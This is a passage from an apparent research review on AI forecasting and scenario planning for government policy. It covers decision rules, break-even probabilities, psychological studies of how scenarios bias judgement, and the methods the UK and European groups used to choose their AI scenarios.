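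But minimax regret would lead her to the same choice even if the fast story had a one-in-a-million chance. The rule favours the reserve whenever $C$ is less than $L-C$, that is, whenever the reserve costs less than half the loss. Maximising expected value leads to the same choice if $p$ is 50%. So in this simple case, a planner who uses minimax regret to avoid making up a probability acts as if the chance of disaster were 50%. That is defensible if she has no idea of the probability, but she usually has some idea.

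The rules can also lead to different choices when there are more options. Suppose she could set up a smaller reserve for 4 million that would prevent 80 million of the losses. The table gives each option's total cost in millions, using the forecaster's 19% probability for the fast story.

| Option | Chip shortage | Steady progress | Fast progress | Largest regret | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
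| No reserve | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90 | 19 |
| Small reserve | 4 | 4 | 24 | 14 | 7.8 |
| Full reserve | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Minimax regret still favours the full reserve, but the small reserve now has the lowest expected cost for any $p$ between 5% and 30%. The bullish forecaster's 40% is above that range, so the two forecasters would now give different advice, and the planner has a reason to find out why they disagree.

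*Robust decision making* starts from the options instead of the forecast. Robert Lempert and two colleagues set it out in a 2003 RAND book. The analyst uses a computer to generate many plausible futures and tests each option in all of them. She then looks for the futures in which a promising option does badly, sees whether a cheap addition would protect against them, and retests the improved option. The aim is to find a *robust choice*, which does acceptably well in every future considered.

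Using this method, the planner would first identify the 100 million loss without a reserve and then look for cheaper protection, such as the small reserve. If the ministry could bear 25 million in any future, both reserves would be robust, and the small one would be cheaper in two of the three stories. If it could bear only 20 million, the small reserve would fail. The 25 million limit is a judgement about what the ministry can tolerate, and the analyst can't get it from a model.

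Robust decision making still uses probabilities. Lempert and colleagues call the usual approach "predict-then-act", because experts supply probabilities for every important uncertainty before anyone compares policies. In robust decision making, the analyst instead ends with a few probabilities that could change the choice. They cite a study of how fast to cut emissions, which found that the best near-term strategy depended mainly on two uncertainties, the chance of large climate damage and the chance of highly variable weather. The analysts could then show how likely each outcome would have to be before a policymaker should abandon the robust strategy. Policymakers could use these break-even probabilities without first agreeing on the actual ones.

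The analyst still has to decide which models, futures and policies to include. Lempert and colleagues admit that their method is in many respects more subjective than predict-then-act, because people have to say openly which futures they will remain vulnerable to. They advise reviewers of such a study to ask what the analysts left out that might make the chosen strategy fail. They also accept that predict-then-act is probably more useful when science can set firm limits on the problem, or when there are few ways to hedge against several dangers at once.

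Nakicenovic co-wrote this paper three years after his reply to Schneider, and by then the two sides were closer than the exchange in *Nature* suggests. Schneider wanted probabilities because policymakers have to choose. Lempert and colleagues accepted that a policymaker may need some, but wanted to find out which ones before asking experts for them. Dessai and Hulme thought the need for probabilities depended on the context. A city that repairs its leaking water pipes will save water in almost any climate. But when it decides how high to build a sea wall, it can hardly avoid thinking about probabilities, because each extra metre costs money and helps only if the sea rises that far.

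### Why AI scenario writers decline to give likelihoods

The Government Office for Science places likelihoods outside the scope of its work and holds that collecting more data or calculating probabilities can't resolve deep uncertainty. Its scenarios, like the OECD's, are not mutually exclusive.

The claim about deep uncertainty is true, but it isn't a reason to avoid probabilities. A 19% chance describes how uncertain the forecaster is and isn't meant to remove that uncertainty. The office makes rougher judgements of the same kind in its own findings, where it writes that AI systems will "likely" work more autonomously by 2030 and that it expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated. It also had to judge likelihood to decide which futures were plausible enough to include.

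Overlap between scenarios is an obstacle to assigning them probabilities, but forecasters can remove it. A forecaster could ask what the best systems will be able to do on 31 December 2030 and divide the possible answers into classes that don't overlap. The classes would no longer match the scenarios exactly, but that is a minor drawback if somebody has to use them to make a decision.

The office's best reason for not giving probabilities is that it wrote one set of scenarios for the whole government, and departments face different losses. The labour ministry may care about a time horizon above sixteen working years, while a department that protects power stations may care about the first AI system that can break into one. A single probability for Take-Off would suit neither. Each department could work out its own break-even probability and then ask forecasters about the class of futures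 that would cause its losses. Officials can also use the scenarios without probabilities to find out how a policy would fail, which is what the office mainly intends them for.

### The case for scenario planning in AI governance

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI risk, argues more broadly that people who work on AI governance should use scenarios alongside forecasts because neither AI experts nor skilled forecasters predict AI reliably. AI experts disagree widely, and their answers change with the wording of the question. Forecasters prefer to start from how often similar events have happened, but no earlier event is similar enough to the arrival of human-level AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 contest, experts and superforecasters debated the risk of human extinction from AI for months, but their estimates didn't converge.

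The evidence on forecasting is less one-sided than this suggests. Convergence Analysis cites a study that found Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress. It also cites Mühlbacher and Scoblic, who looked at a different set of AI questions and thought Metaculus did better than that, although they thought AI questions were harder than most. More recently, forecasters have made good predictions of some AI benchmark results a year ahead.

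Poor forecasts would not show that scenarios lead to better decisions. Showing that would require comparing planners who used scenarios with planners who used forecasts. Some ways of choosing scenarios also depend on forecasts. Convergence Analysis describes one study that chose its scenarios by grouping experts' predictions, and concedes that those scenarios are only as predictive as the experts.

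Its better argument is that planners need to consider some questions together. Suppose human-level AI could arrive in five years or in twenty, and making it safe could be easy or hard. If they considered each question separately, most people worried about risk would prefer twenty years and easy safety. But if safety is easy, an early arrival might be better, because people would get the benefits sooner. A planner who looked only at a probability range for the arrival date would miss this, whereas one using a grid of scenarios would have to consider both questions at once.

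Convergence Analysis also accepts the main point of Schneider's argument. Ideally a strategy would work in every scenario, but Convergence expects most to work in only some, so planners will have to decide which scenarios are more likely. It therefore recommends using scenarios partly to find the right questions for forecasters. The planner found such a question when she worked out that she needed to know whether $p$ was above 10%.

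### RAND's advice

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues tell planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not to pick a single date to plan around. They compare artificial general intelligence to a war over Taiwan. Defence planners disagree about how likely such a war is, but they prepare for it anyway because it is plausible and would have grave consequences.

Large language models did most of the drafting of this report, as its authors disclose. Human researchers supplied outlines, checked the facts and revised the drafts, correcting invented citations and overstated claims. Readers can judge the advice by its reasoning, whoever drafted it. But the report synthesizes published work, much of which was probably in the models' training data, so its agreement with that work is not independent support for it.

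The comparison with Taiwan justifies making a plan, but it doesn't establish how much a government should spend. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can justify almost any amount of spending to prepare for early arrival by arguing that being unprepared would be worse than preparing too soon. They recommend investments that are useful in many scenarios, such as technical expertise in government and the capacity to test AI systems. For policies that make sense only if AI arrives early or only if it arrives late, they ask decision-makers to state the assumption openly and reconsider it as evidence comes in. Decision-makers could state it precisely as a break-even probability.

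They think governments can adjust labour policy as job losses appear, but must build the means to do so in advance, since retraining capacity and unemployment insurance take years to set up. Suppose the planner could wait and create the full reserve only when programmers started losing their jobs. Acting late would cost 25 million instead of 10, but she would pay only if the fast story came true. The expected cost of waiting would be $25p$ million, so she should set up the reserve now only if $p$ is above 40%, and at 19% she should wait.

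That assumes she would always notice in time. If she had only a 50% chance of acting before the losses occurred, the expected cost of waiting would be

$$p\,(0.5\times25+0.5\times100)=62.5p$$

and the break-even probability would fall to 16%. At 19%, she should now act at once. So the decision depends on how much warning she would get as well as on how likely the fast story is. Sarma and colleagues recommend watching for concrete signs that would lead planners to reconsider, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. They also warn against tying automatic responses to such signs, because people find it hard to specify the right threshold in advance.

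They also object that a decision-maker who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether her own action would change it. They think this is partly why governments have made so little use of forecasts, and they want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the outlook would change under a different policy. The planner's calculation already assumes an answer to one such question, that the full reserve would prevent all 100 million of the losses. If retraining worked badly and prevented only 40 million, the break-even probability for setting up the full reserve now, compared with having none, would rise from 10% to 25%, and a forecast of 19% would not justify the spending even if it were perfectly calibrated.

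## What do stories and ranges do to people's judgement?

People tend to think an event is more likely after reading a story about how it might happen. They also tend to make better decisions when a forecast comes with a probability, at least in simple tasks with quick feedback. Both findings come from experiments, mostly with students. The evidence is mixed on whether scenarios make people less overconfident.

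### Why a detailed story can seem likelier

Every added detail makes a story less probable, as the planner's third story showed. But people often judge an outcome together with a cause to be more likely than the outcome alone, a mistake that psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether it affects forecasts. In April 1982 they asked 245 Canadian students to estimate the probability of several events in 1983. Half the students judged an outcome alone, and the other half judged it together with a cause. That July they repeated the test with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

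| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Judges | Average estimate, outcome alone | Average estimate, with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

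The professionals who judged the longer story about Poland thought it more than three times as likely as others thought the diplomatic break alone. Each person saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves, and the experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth. The students who judged the flood alone may not have thought of earthquakes, in which case the story corrected an oversight. But a planner who compares a detailed story with a vague one will tend to favour the detailed one for a reason unrelated to its likelihood.

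The effect depends largely on the link between cause and outcome. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Some 58% chose the second, which can't be more likely than the first. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men, the share fell to 29%.

They suggested that people naturally ask how likely the outcome would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher figure raises their estimate for the whole story. In the planner's third story, the forecaster gave the government race a 30% chance if all the earlier events had happened, but gave the whole story only about a 3% chance. A reader who finds the race believable given those events may give the whole story a probability much closer to 30%.

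People can rate a more detailed outcome as likelier even when they are betting money, so misunderstanding the word "probability" doesn't fully explain the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman had 125 students choose a sequence of colours from rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, and students could win $25 if their sequence came up. One sequence was the same as another with an extra green at the front, so it couldn't be likelier, but 65% bet on it, probably because it had a more typical share of greens. People make the mistake much less often when a question asks about frequencies, so "3 in 100 futures" may be a safer way to give the chance of a detailed story than "3%".

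Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on a probability. They warned against using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities. Scenarios also favour outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. For example, a plan with eight independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, sounds safe but has only a 43% chance of working. It is easy to write a story in which the plan succeeds, but it could fail in dozens of ways, each too unlikely to seem worth a story.

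### Imagining an outcome

Even a story with little detail may affect people's judgement. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but did not predict a better win–loss record.

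Some of the students also had to explain the imagined event, which made no difference. Carroll concluded that people judge an event more likely when they can picture it easily, whether or not they have worked out reasons for it. He compared only people who had imagined opposite outcomes, so his result doesn't show how far either group moved from its original opinion. The mixed football result suggests that the effect is stronger for some questions than for others.

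Imagining an outcome can also change what people do. In experiments by Gregory and colleagues in 1982, homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they later had the chance. If the same happens with AI scenarios, an official who pictures mass unemployment among programmers may become more willing to pay for retraining, even if she has learned nothing new about how likely that unemployment is.

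### Probabilities that add up to more than one

Publishing several contrasting stories does not necessarily solve this problem, because people can come to see all of them as more likely instead of letting each offset the others. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that experts who worked through scenarios for political futures, such as the possible break-up of Canada, ended up with probabilities that summed to more than one. As each future became easier to imagine, they raised its probability without lowering the others enough. The experts most prone to this were those he called foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory and were usually the better forecasters.

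The planner's forecaster gave a 19% chance of a horizon above sixteen working years, which leaves 81% for a shorter one. Suppose the planner then asks him for separate probabilities for four main causes of a long horizon. He says 12% for automated research, 9% for a new training method, 8% for better chips and 7% for a government crash programme. These add up to 36%. If he leaves the chance of a shorter horizon at 81%, his total is 117%.

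Dividing everything by 1.17 brings the total back to 100%, but the long horizon now has a probability of 31% instead of 19%. Rescaling removes the contradiction but not the effect of the four stories. To treat both sides equally, the planner would also have to ask about the separate ways progress could fall short. Even then, she couldn't be sure that 19% was the better estimate, since the forecaster may have overlooked some of the causes at first.

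Intelligence analysts make similar mistakes. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* tested a technique in which analysts compare how well the evidence fits several competing hypotheses. The technique did not improve their accuracy. Whether or not they used it, analysts gave a possibility a different probability when the researchers split it into parts. Correcting the judgements to obey the rules of probability, and then combining those of several analysts, reduced the average error by 61%. That figure covers both steps, so correcting one person's probabilities alone might not help as much.

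### Do scenarios make people less overconfident?

Supporters of scenario planning have long argued that it helps people take a wider view. In 1993 Schoemaker, an expert on business strategy, tested this with master's students in business. They chose strategic issues they knew about and gave ranges for quantities such as profit margin or market share. After using scenarios, they widened their ranges. Schoemaker suggested that scenarios counteract overconfidence by using another bias, people's tendency to find detailed stories too believable. A story about an extreme outcome can therefore persuade them to take it seriously.

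Three years later, Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite. In their experiment, psychology students made forecasts over five decades for matters such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate. Those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group that had read none. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) suggests that the results may differ because Schoemaker had no control group, or because his students knew more about their subjects.

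Kuhn and Sniezek's design gives better evidence of cause and effect, since Schoemaker's students might have widened their ranges simply because someone asked them to think again. But reading a few scenarios about Chicago is very different from working through the future of one's own company. The two results don't show whether a ministry that held a good scenario workshop would become less overconfident.

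Scenarios may help with another bias. *Framing bias* means choosing differently depending on whether the same options are described as gains or losses. In a well-known example from Kahneman and Tversky, a disease threatens 600 people. Most respondents preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 of them to a gamble on saving everyone. But when the same choice was described as 400 certain deaths or a gamble on nobody dying, most preferred the gamble. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced framing bias. It also had a better effect on decision quality than traditional planning tools, but the students rated that quality themselves, so the ratings aren't independent evidence that they chose well.

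### How experts changed their minds

Phadnis and colleagues studied people closer to the planner's position. They ran three workshops for US transport agencies, which had to decide what roads, railways and ports a region would need over the next 30 years. The experts who took part included company executives, transport planners and academics. Each judged a list of investments beforehand, spent the morning working through one scenario with a group, and then judged the investments again. In the afternoon the groups compared their findings across all the scenarios and gave their final judgements.

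The workshops changed many opinions but not overall confidence. At an ocean port, experts changed 198 of 285 judgements, about 70%, between the start and the end. Their average confidence was 81.1% before and 81.4% after.

The scenario that an expert worked with affected whether their judgements became more or less favourable. At the port, 47% of the judgements that changed after the morning session became more favourable to the investment. That share rose to 63% for investments that the expert's group had found useful in its scenario. The share that became less favourable was 53% overall and 69% for investments that the group had found wasteful. The researchers had randomly assigned experts to scenarios within each type of organisation, so the groups should have started with similar views. But the experts' own votes decided which investments counted as useful, so part of the link between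 scenario and judgement comes from how the researchers measured it.

Experts who were certain beforehand changed 37% of their judgements, compared with 71% for all participants. An official who has already made up her mind may therefore get little from a single scenario, even though she may need one most.

For the third workshop, 27 experts recommended one of four ways to fund each of 13 types of infrastructure, both before and after taking part. Recommendations for the least flexible way, paying for specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%, while those for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. This is the best evidence here that scenarios affect real planning choices, but there was no control group, and the statistical tests treated the 351 recommendations from 27 people as if they were independent. Nobody knows whether the flexible choices were better, since the investments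 would have to serve the region for decades.

The people who write scenarios can also be influenced. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* found, in laboratory and field studies with managers, executives and postgraduates, that showing participants real but one-sided views of the business world could greatly change how they saw the future and what scenarios they developed. A workshop that opens with an enthusiastic talk about AI may therefore produce different scenarios from one that opens with a talk about a stock market bubble.

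### Scenarios alongside a chart

AI planners often see scenarios next to a chart of past progress. *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) tested this combination with 68 business students. The students saw charts of 20 weeks of demand for six phones and tablets, then forecast the next week's demand and decided how many of each product to make. One group saw only the charts, a second also read mild best-case and worst-case scenarios, and a third read strong ones.

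Students who read scenarios made worse forecasts. Their average error was 24.3 units with mild scenarios and 23.4 with strong ones, compared with 16.9 for students without scenarios. An ordinary forecasting program had an error of 10.7. The students who read scenarios also made worse production decisions, which would have led to average sales of 628 units (mild) and 643 (strong), compared with 665 for the group without them. They still rated the scenarios' usefulness for forecasting above 4 out of 5.

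The students had both a best-case and a worst-case scenario, but they seem to have paid attention mainly to the one that matched the latest week's demand. If demand had just been above average, they took the best case seriously and discounted the worst case. On the less noisy charts, each extra unit of demand in the last week raised the next forecast by about 1.1 units without scenarios and 1.5 with them.

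The task was unfair to scenarios in one respect, because Goodwin and colleagues generated demand at random around a fixed average of 125 units. News in the stories about a promotion or a troubled supplier therefore had no bearing on the outcome, though in real life such news can matter. The experiment shows that stories can distort how people read a chart, but not how often they do more good than harm.

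### Are people better with probabilities?

People often state ranges that are too narrow. Goodwin and colleagues also asked students how likely demand was to fall within 5% of each forecast, and used the answers to work out how much variation each student expected. Only six of the 408 estimates were too wide. Among students without scenarios, the implied standard deviation averaged about 4.8 units when the true value was 12.5, and 5.4 when it was 25, so they barely noticed that some products were twice as unpredictable as others. Even if centred on the right value, 80% intervals based on these standard deviations would have contained the actual demand only about 38% of the time for the steadier products and 22% for the others. The scenarios made no significant difference to this overconfidence.

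But people can use good probabilities that someone else supplies. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes an experiment in which 304 students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 120 winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 of a virtual budget on salting the roads. If they didn't and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $6,000 penalty. The students could earn a few real dollars by managing the budget well.

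The manager faces the same kind of choice as the planner with the retraining reserve, and the break-even probability is 1,000/6,000, or 16.7%. Suppose the forecast low is 35°F, three degrees above freezing, with a 20% chance of frost. Salting costs $1,000 and not salting costs $1,200 on average, so the manager should salt. Someone who saw only "35°F" might reasonably think the roads were safe.

*The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011) summarises three related experiments in which students used forecasts to decide whether to salt roads against frost. In one, some students saw only the temperature, while others also saw the probability of frost, the number of similar nights in 100 that would bring frost, or a recommendation on whether to salt. Across the three experiments, students with information about uncertainty salted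 more often when they should have, and held back more often when that was the better choice. They also trusted the forecasts more. Their decisions were still not the best possible.

Surprisingly, students who received a recommendation did no better than those who saw only the temperature, and adding a recommendation to a probability gave no benefit. Students grew reluctant to salt when the forecasts became less accurate, even though in LeClerc's experiment the chance of frost on those nights was never below 26%, high enough that they should have salted every time. Students who were told about the uncertainty were less reluctant. An adviser who worries that officials won't understand a 19% chance would therefore be unwise to replace it with a simple instruction.

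These experiments support reporting the probability of crossing a threshold that matters to the decision. An interval from 200 to 80,000 hours is harder to use, because the planner has to work out how much probability lies above her threshold of sixteen working years. She may also mistake the ends of the interval for limits. Giving her the probability for her threshold along with the interval would serve her better.

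### Does the middle scenario mislead people?

Scenario writers often advise against publishing three scenarios because they expect readers to take the middle one as the forecast and ignore the others. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. In 1987, Schnaars and Topol gave people optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios along with charts of past data. According to Goodwin and colleagues, the scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts but not more accurate. This could be because readers settled on the middle scenario or, more simply, because extra information of any kind makes people more confident.

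Goodwin and colleagues left out a middle scenario to draw attention to the extremes. Their students were just as overconfident, and focused on whichever extreme matched the latest data. Removing the middle scenario therefore doesn't ensure that readers consider the full range. Readers can also assume a midpoint between two scenarios, or settle on the inner two of four.

The harm from settling on the middle scenario depends on the decision. The planner's middle story has a horizon of 2,000 hours, half the forecaster's median of 4,000, which is a small error for a range this wide. The greater danger is that she stops thinking about the fast story. The forecaster gives a 19% chance of a horizon at least as long as the one in that story, and most of the planner's possible losses would come from a horizon that long. Researchers could test whether an even number of scenarios helps by giving some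 readers three stories and others the same three plus a fourth, even faster one. If readers do settle on the middle, the fourth story should noticeably raise their estimates of the horizon.

### Readers of AI scenarios

None of these experiments involved AI scenarios or timelines, and there is little research on how people respond to them. Many readers took *AI 2027* as a prediction for 2027, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of this came from the story and how much from its title.

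The conjunction fallacy probably affects how people judge AI stories, since Tversky and Kahneman found it among professional forecasters judging unique political events, which are much like the events in those stories. Tetlock's result is also likely to apply to AI experts who work through a set of scenarios and then give probabilities. But detail could also make disaster seem less likely. Someone who reads a precise account of an AI disaster and finds a single step absurd may dismiss every other route to disaster too.

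Goodwin and colleagues' numbers don't apply directly to METR's time horizons, which have risen for years, because the charts in their experiment had no trend. A new record in time horizons is some evidence about the future, which a good week in the experiment was not. Still, a record may lead readers to give a fast scenario more attention than the measurement justifies, and a disappointing result may do the same for a slow scenario.

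The benefit of stating probabilities is also less certain for AI. In the salting game, the probabilities were accurate by design, and players saw the outcome after every decision. The planner makes one decision and may wait years to learn whether it was right. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the research, found no systematic study of how people's decisions change when they are told about uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge. Much more research covers uncertainty about future events that vary by chance, such as the weather. A forecast of AI in 2030 involves both kinds of uncertainty.

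The review describes an experiment in which Tversky and Shafir asked students to imagine that they could buy a holiday package. Students who didn't yet know whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book than those who knew the result, and some would pay a small sum to put off the decision. If officials react to a wide range for AI in the same way, they may wait for a better forecast even when the current one already justifies a measure such as the retraining reserve.

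## How does the method of choosing scenarios change the set?

Five uncertainties with two possible outcomes each can combine in 32 ways. Few readers can use more than about five scenarios, so a forecasting team has to discard most of the combinations. There are 201,376 ways to pick five scenarios out of 32, so two teams with the same beliefs about AI can publish sets with no scenario in common.

The simplest solution is to consider only two uncertainties. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes the usual workshop version, in which a small group crosses the two factors it considers most uncertain to get four stories. The planner at the labour ministry might cross the speed of AI progress with the speed of uptake by firms. One of her four stories would combine fast progress with slow uptake. In that story, AI systems could do a year's work on their own, but firms would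 hardly use them because of liability law or public distrust, and most programmers would keep their jobs.

With this method, nobody can drop an awkward corner of the grid unnoticed. But the stories can include only what is on the axes or follows from them. If the ownership of the best systems matters more than either of the planner's two factors, she won't learn that from any of her four stories. Six uncertainties give 15 possible pairs of axes, so the choice of axes determines most of the result before anyone writes a story.

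### How the British office chose its scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes how the office made its first set of scenarios in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. The office wanted to include more than two uncertainties, so it used *morphological analysis*. In this method, a team lists the important factors, gives each a few possible outcomes, and removes combinations of outcomes that don't fit together.

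1. The team listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics.
2. It gave each of the five two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. The office called this an "unrealistically binary simplification" but needed it to keep the numbers manageable.
3. It compared every outcome with the outcomes on the other axes, which makes 40 pairs, and removed combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent. This cut the 32 combinations to 13.
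4. Experts voted on the 13 to help the office find five that were diverse and interesting enough.

Comparing pairs saves a lot of work, but each judgement has a large effect. If experts decide that two outcomes can't occur together, they remove eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties can still combine in eight ways. Four such decisions can leave just 13 combinations. A mistake about one pair can therefore permanently remove several good scenarios.

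The experts' vote then narrowed the scenarios to one of 1,287 possible sets of five. The experts were no longer choosing on plausibility alone and could prefer a scenario because it was unusual or raised a difficult policy question. The office also wanted scenarios that would stretch officials' thinking. It left out any that were largely benign, because most of the experts thought that a good outcome would require government action, which the scenarios exclude.

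For the 2026 set, the Government Office for Science kept the method but added a sixth axis by separating labour displacement from adoption. It had previously treated them as one uncertainty, which made it hard to describe a country that uses AI widely and loses few jobs. It also rewrote every scenario and added Augmented Growth, which has entirely new themes, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities than the old, gloomy set. The new scenario's inclusion therefore isn't evidence that such a future had become more likely.

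| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4, because the office assumes that people will use AI more as it improves. None of the five scenarios shows capable AI spreading slowly and fewer workers losing their jobs. A planner who relied on the set might close courses for beginners as soon as AI systems became much better, while firms were still hiring beginners.

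Take-Off is also the only scenario with capability above 3, and it has the lowest possible score for security. A reader can't tell from the set whether the office thinks AI this capable would necessarily be dangerous or simply chose a dangerous example. Five scenarios can't cover every combination of six axes, so gaps like this don't show that the office was careless.

Users can narrow the set further. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed high capability and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because it saw its strategic question as how the health system would use advanced AI, not whether advanced AI would exist. This is a sensible way to study the pressures of advanced AI. But adoption scores 4 or 5 in all three original scenarios, so a hospital plan that depends on capable AI arriving on time would need a separate test against slow progress or slow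 uptake.

### The Centre for Future Generations: from 512 combinations to ten

The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* describes a similar process with more factors. The team began with 25 and kept the nine it considered most relevant to decisions and least dependent on one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI systems can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers.

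The team then discarded pairs and triplets of answers that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it thought governments would probably not make AI a security priority without the rapid gains such research would bring. It also left out the combination of powerful, freely available models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers.

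The four rules spelled out in the team's method note would, on their own, have left 210 of the 512 combinations. The team then grouped similar combinations into about ten stories, using its own judgement of which differences mattered. The grouping would have reduced the number about twentyfold, compared with less than threefold for the rules. It is also much harder for readers to check a judgement that two futures are versions of the same story than to argue with a rule. The printed codes for some rules also don't match their wording. For instance, the code for the rule about freely available models describes models that people do misuse.

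Expert feedback changed the stories again. The team had assumed that a state-backed arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some reviewers argued that rival powers might settle into a long standoff. The final set includes both endings. The Centre for Future Generations had excluded people directly affiliated with the AI industry from its group of 20 experts, which kept out commercial interests but also some of the people who knew the most about the systems.

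The nine factors do not include the speed of uptake. The European team classed it as a consequence of capability, competition and safety, and classed job losses as largely a consequence of how autonomous AI systems become. The British office assumed a link between capability and uptake, so neither treated uptake as an independent factor. This is reasonable for a study of the technology, but for a labour ministry, uptake and job losses are the main subject.

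### Cross-impact balances

A team can instead ask experts how strong such a link is. In morphological analysis, two outcomes are either compatible or not. In a *cross-impact balance*, a method that Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, experts also score how strongly each outcome promotes or hinders the outcomes of every other factor. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, use a scale from −3 to +3 and give the rule as follows. Suppose that a scenario gives each factor $k$ the outcome $s_k$, and that $a$ is one possible outcome of factor $m$. Write $I(s_k,a)$ for the score that $s_k$ gives to $a$. Adding up these scores from all the other factors gives the total support for $a$:

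$$S(a)=\sum_{k\neq m}I(s_k,a)$$

The scenario is *consistent* if every factor has the outcome with the most support, or ties for the most.

The example below uses invented scores. Each row shows how much one outcome promotes fast AI progress, wide uptake by firms and strong rivalry between governments. The opposite outcomes get the same scores with the sign reversed.

| If this happens | Fast progress | Wide uptake | Strong rivalry |
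|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | +2 | +2 |
| Slow progress | – | −2 | −2 |
| Wide uptake | +1 | – | −1 |
| Narrow uptake | −1 | – | +1 |
| Strong rivalry | +2 | −3 | – |
| Weak rivalry | 0 | +1 | – |

The −3 represents governments that keep the best systems for themselves, which leaves firms with weaker ones.

The scenario with fast progress, wide uptake and weak rivalry is inconsistent because its own conditions would push governments into a race. Fast progress gets a total of +1 and wide uptake gets +3, so those two outcomes fit. But strong rivalry gets +2 from fast progress and −1 from wide uptake, for a total of +1, which means that weak rivalry gets −1. If rivalry becomes strong, support for wide uptake falls to −1, so uptake narrows. The resulting combination of fast progress, narrow uptake and strong rivalry is consistent.

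Only one other of the eight combinations passes, the one with slow progress, narrow uptake and weak rivalry. A team using morphological analysis would have kept all eight unless it thought some pair of outcomes was impossible. Scoring removed six scenarios, but it also drew attention to fast progress with slow uptake, which the British set lacks.

Very small differences in the experts' scores can change the set. If the experts think that wide uptake reduces rivalry by 2 points instead of 1, strong and weak rivalry tie at zero. The rule allows ties, so fast progress with wide uptake and weak rivalry becomes a third consistent scenario, and the only one in which firms use AI everywhere. A team that publishes a set made this way should therefore publish the scores and say which scenarios remain consistent when the scores change.

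The method also favours settled futures, in which every condition supports the others. The world in 2030 could be halfway through a change, with governments still on good terms and a race about to begin. That future would fail the test even though it might last several years. Ross and Ross acknowledge that the method doesn't represent sudden breaks between settled states, and that a consistent combination can still make an unconvincing story.

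In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) applied the method to the four climate storylines of 2000 and found that they varied widely in internal consistency and, as a set, underrepresented very carbon-intensive development. A group of modellers and experts had worked on those storylines for years, so the finding is a good reason not to rely on careful discussion alone. But a consistent scenario isn't necessarily a likely one, and experts' scores can go out of date, as the highest emission pathway did, partly because renewable energy became cheap.

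### Real and simulated experts

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2023) used expert opinion more directly in *Examining the differential risk from high-level artificial intelligence and the question of control*. They surveyed experts on the likelihood and impact of different developments in AI and grouped the answers into scenarios. This lets experts' judgments of likelihood influence which scenarios are chosen, which the other methods mostly avoid. The set can therefore leave out a future that few of the experts expect, however much damage it would do.

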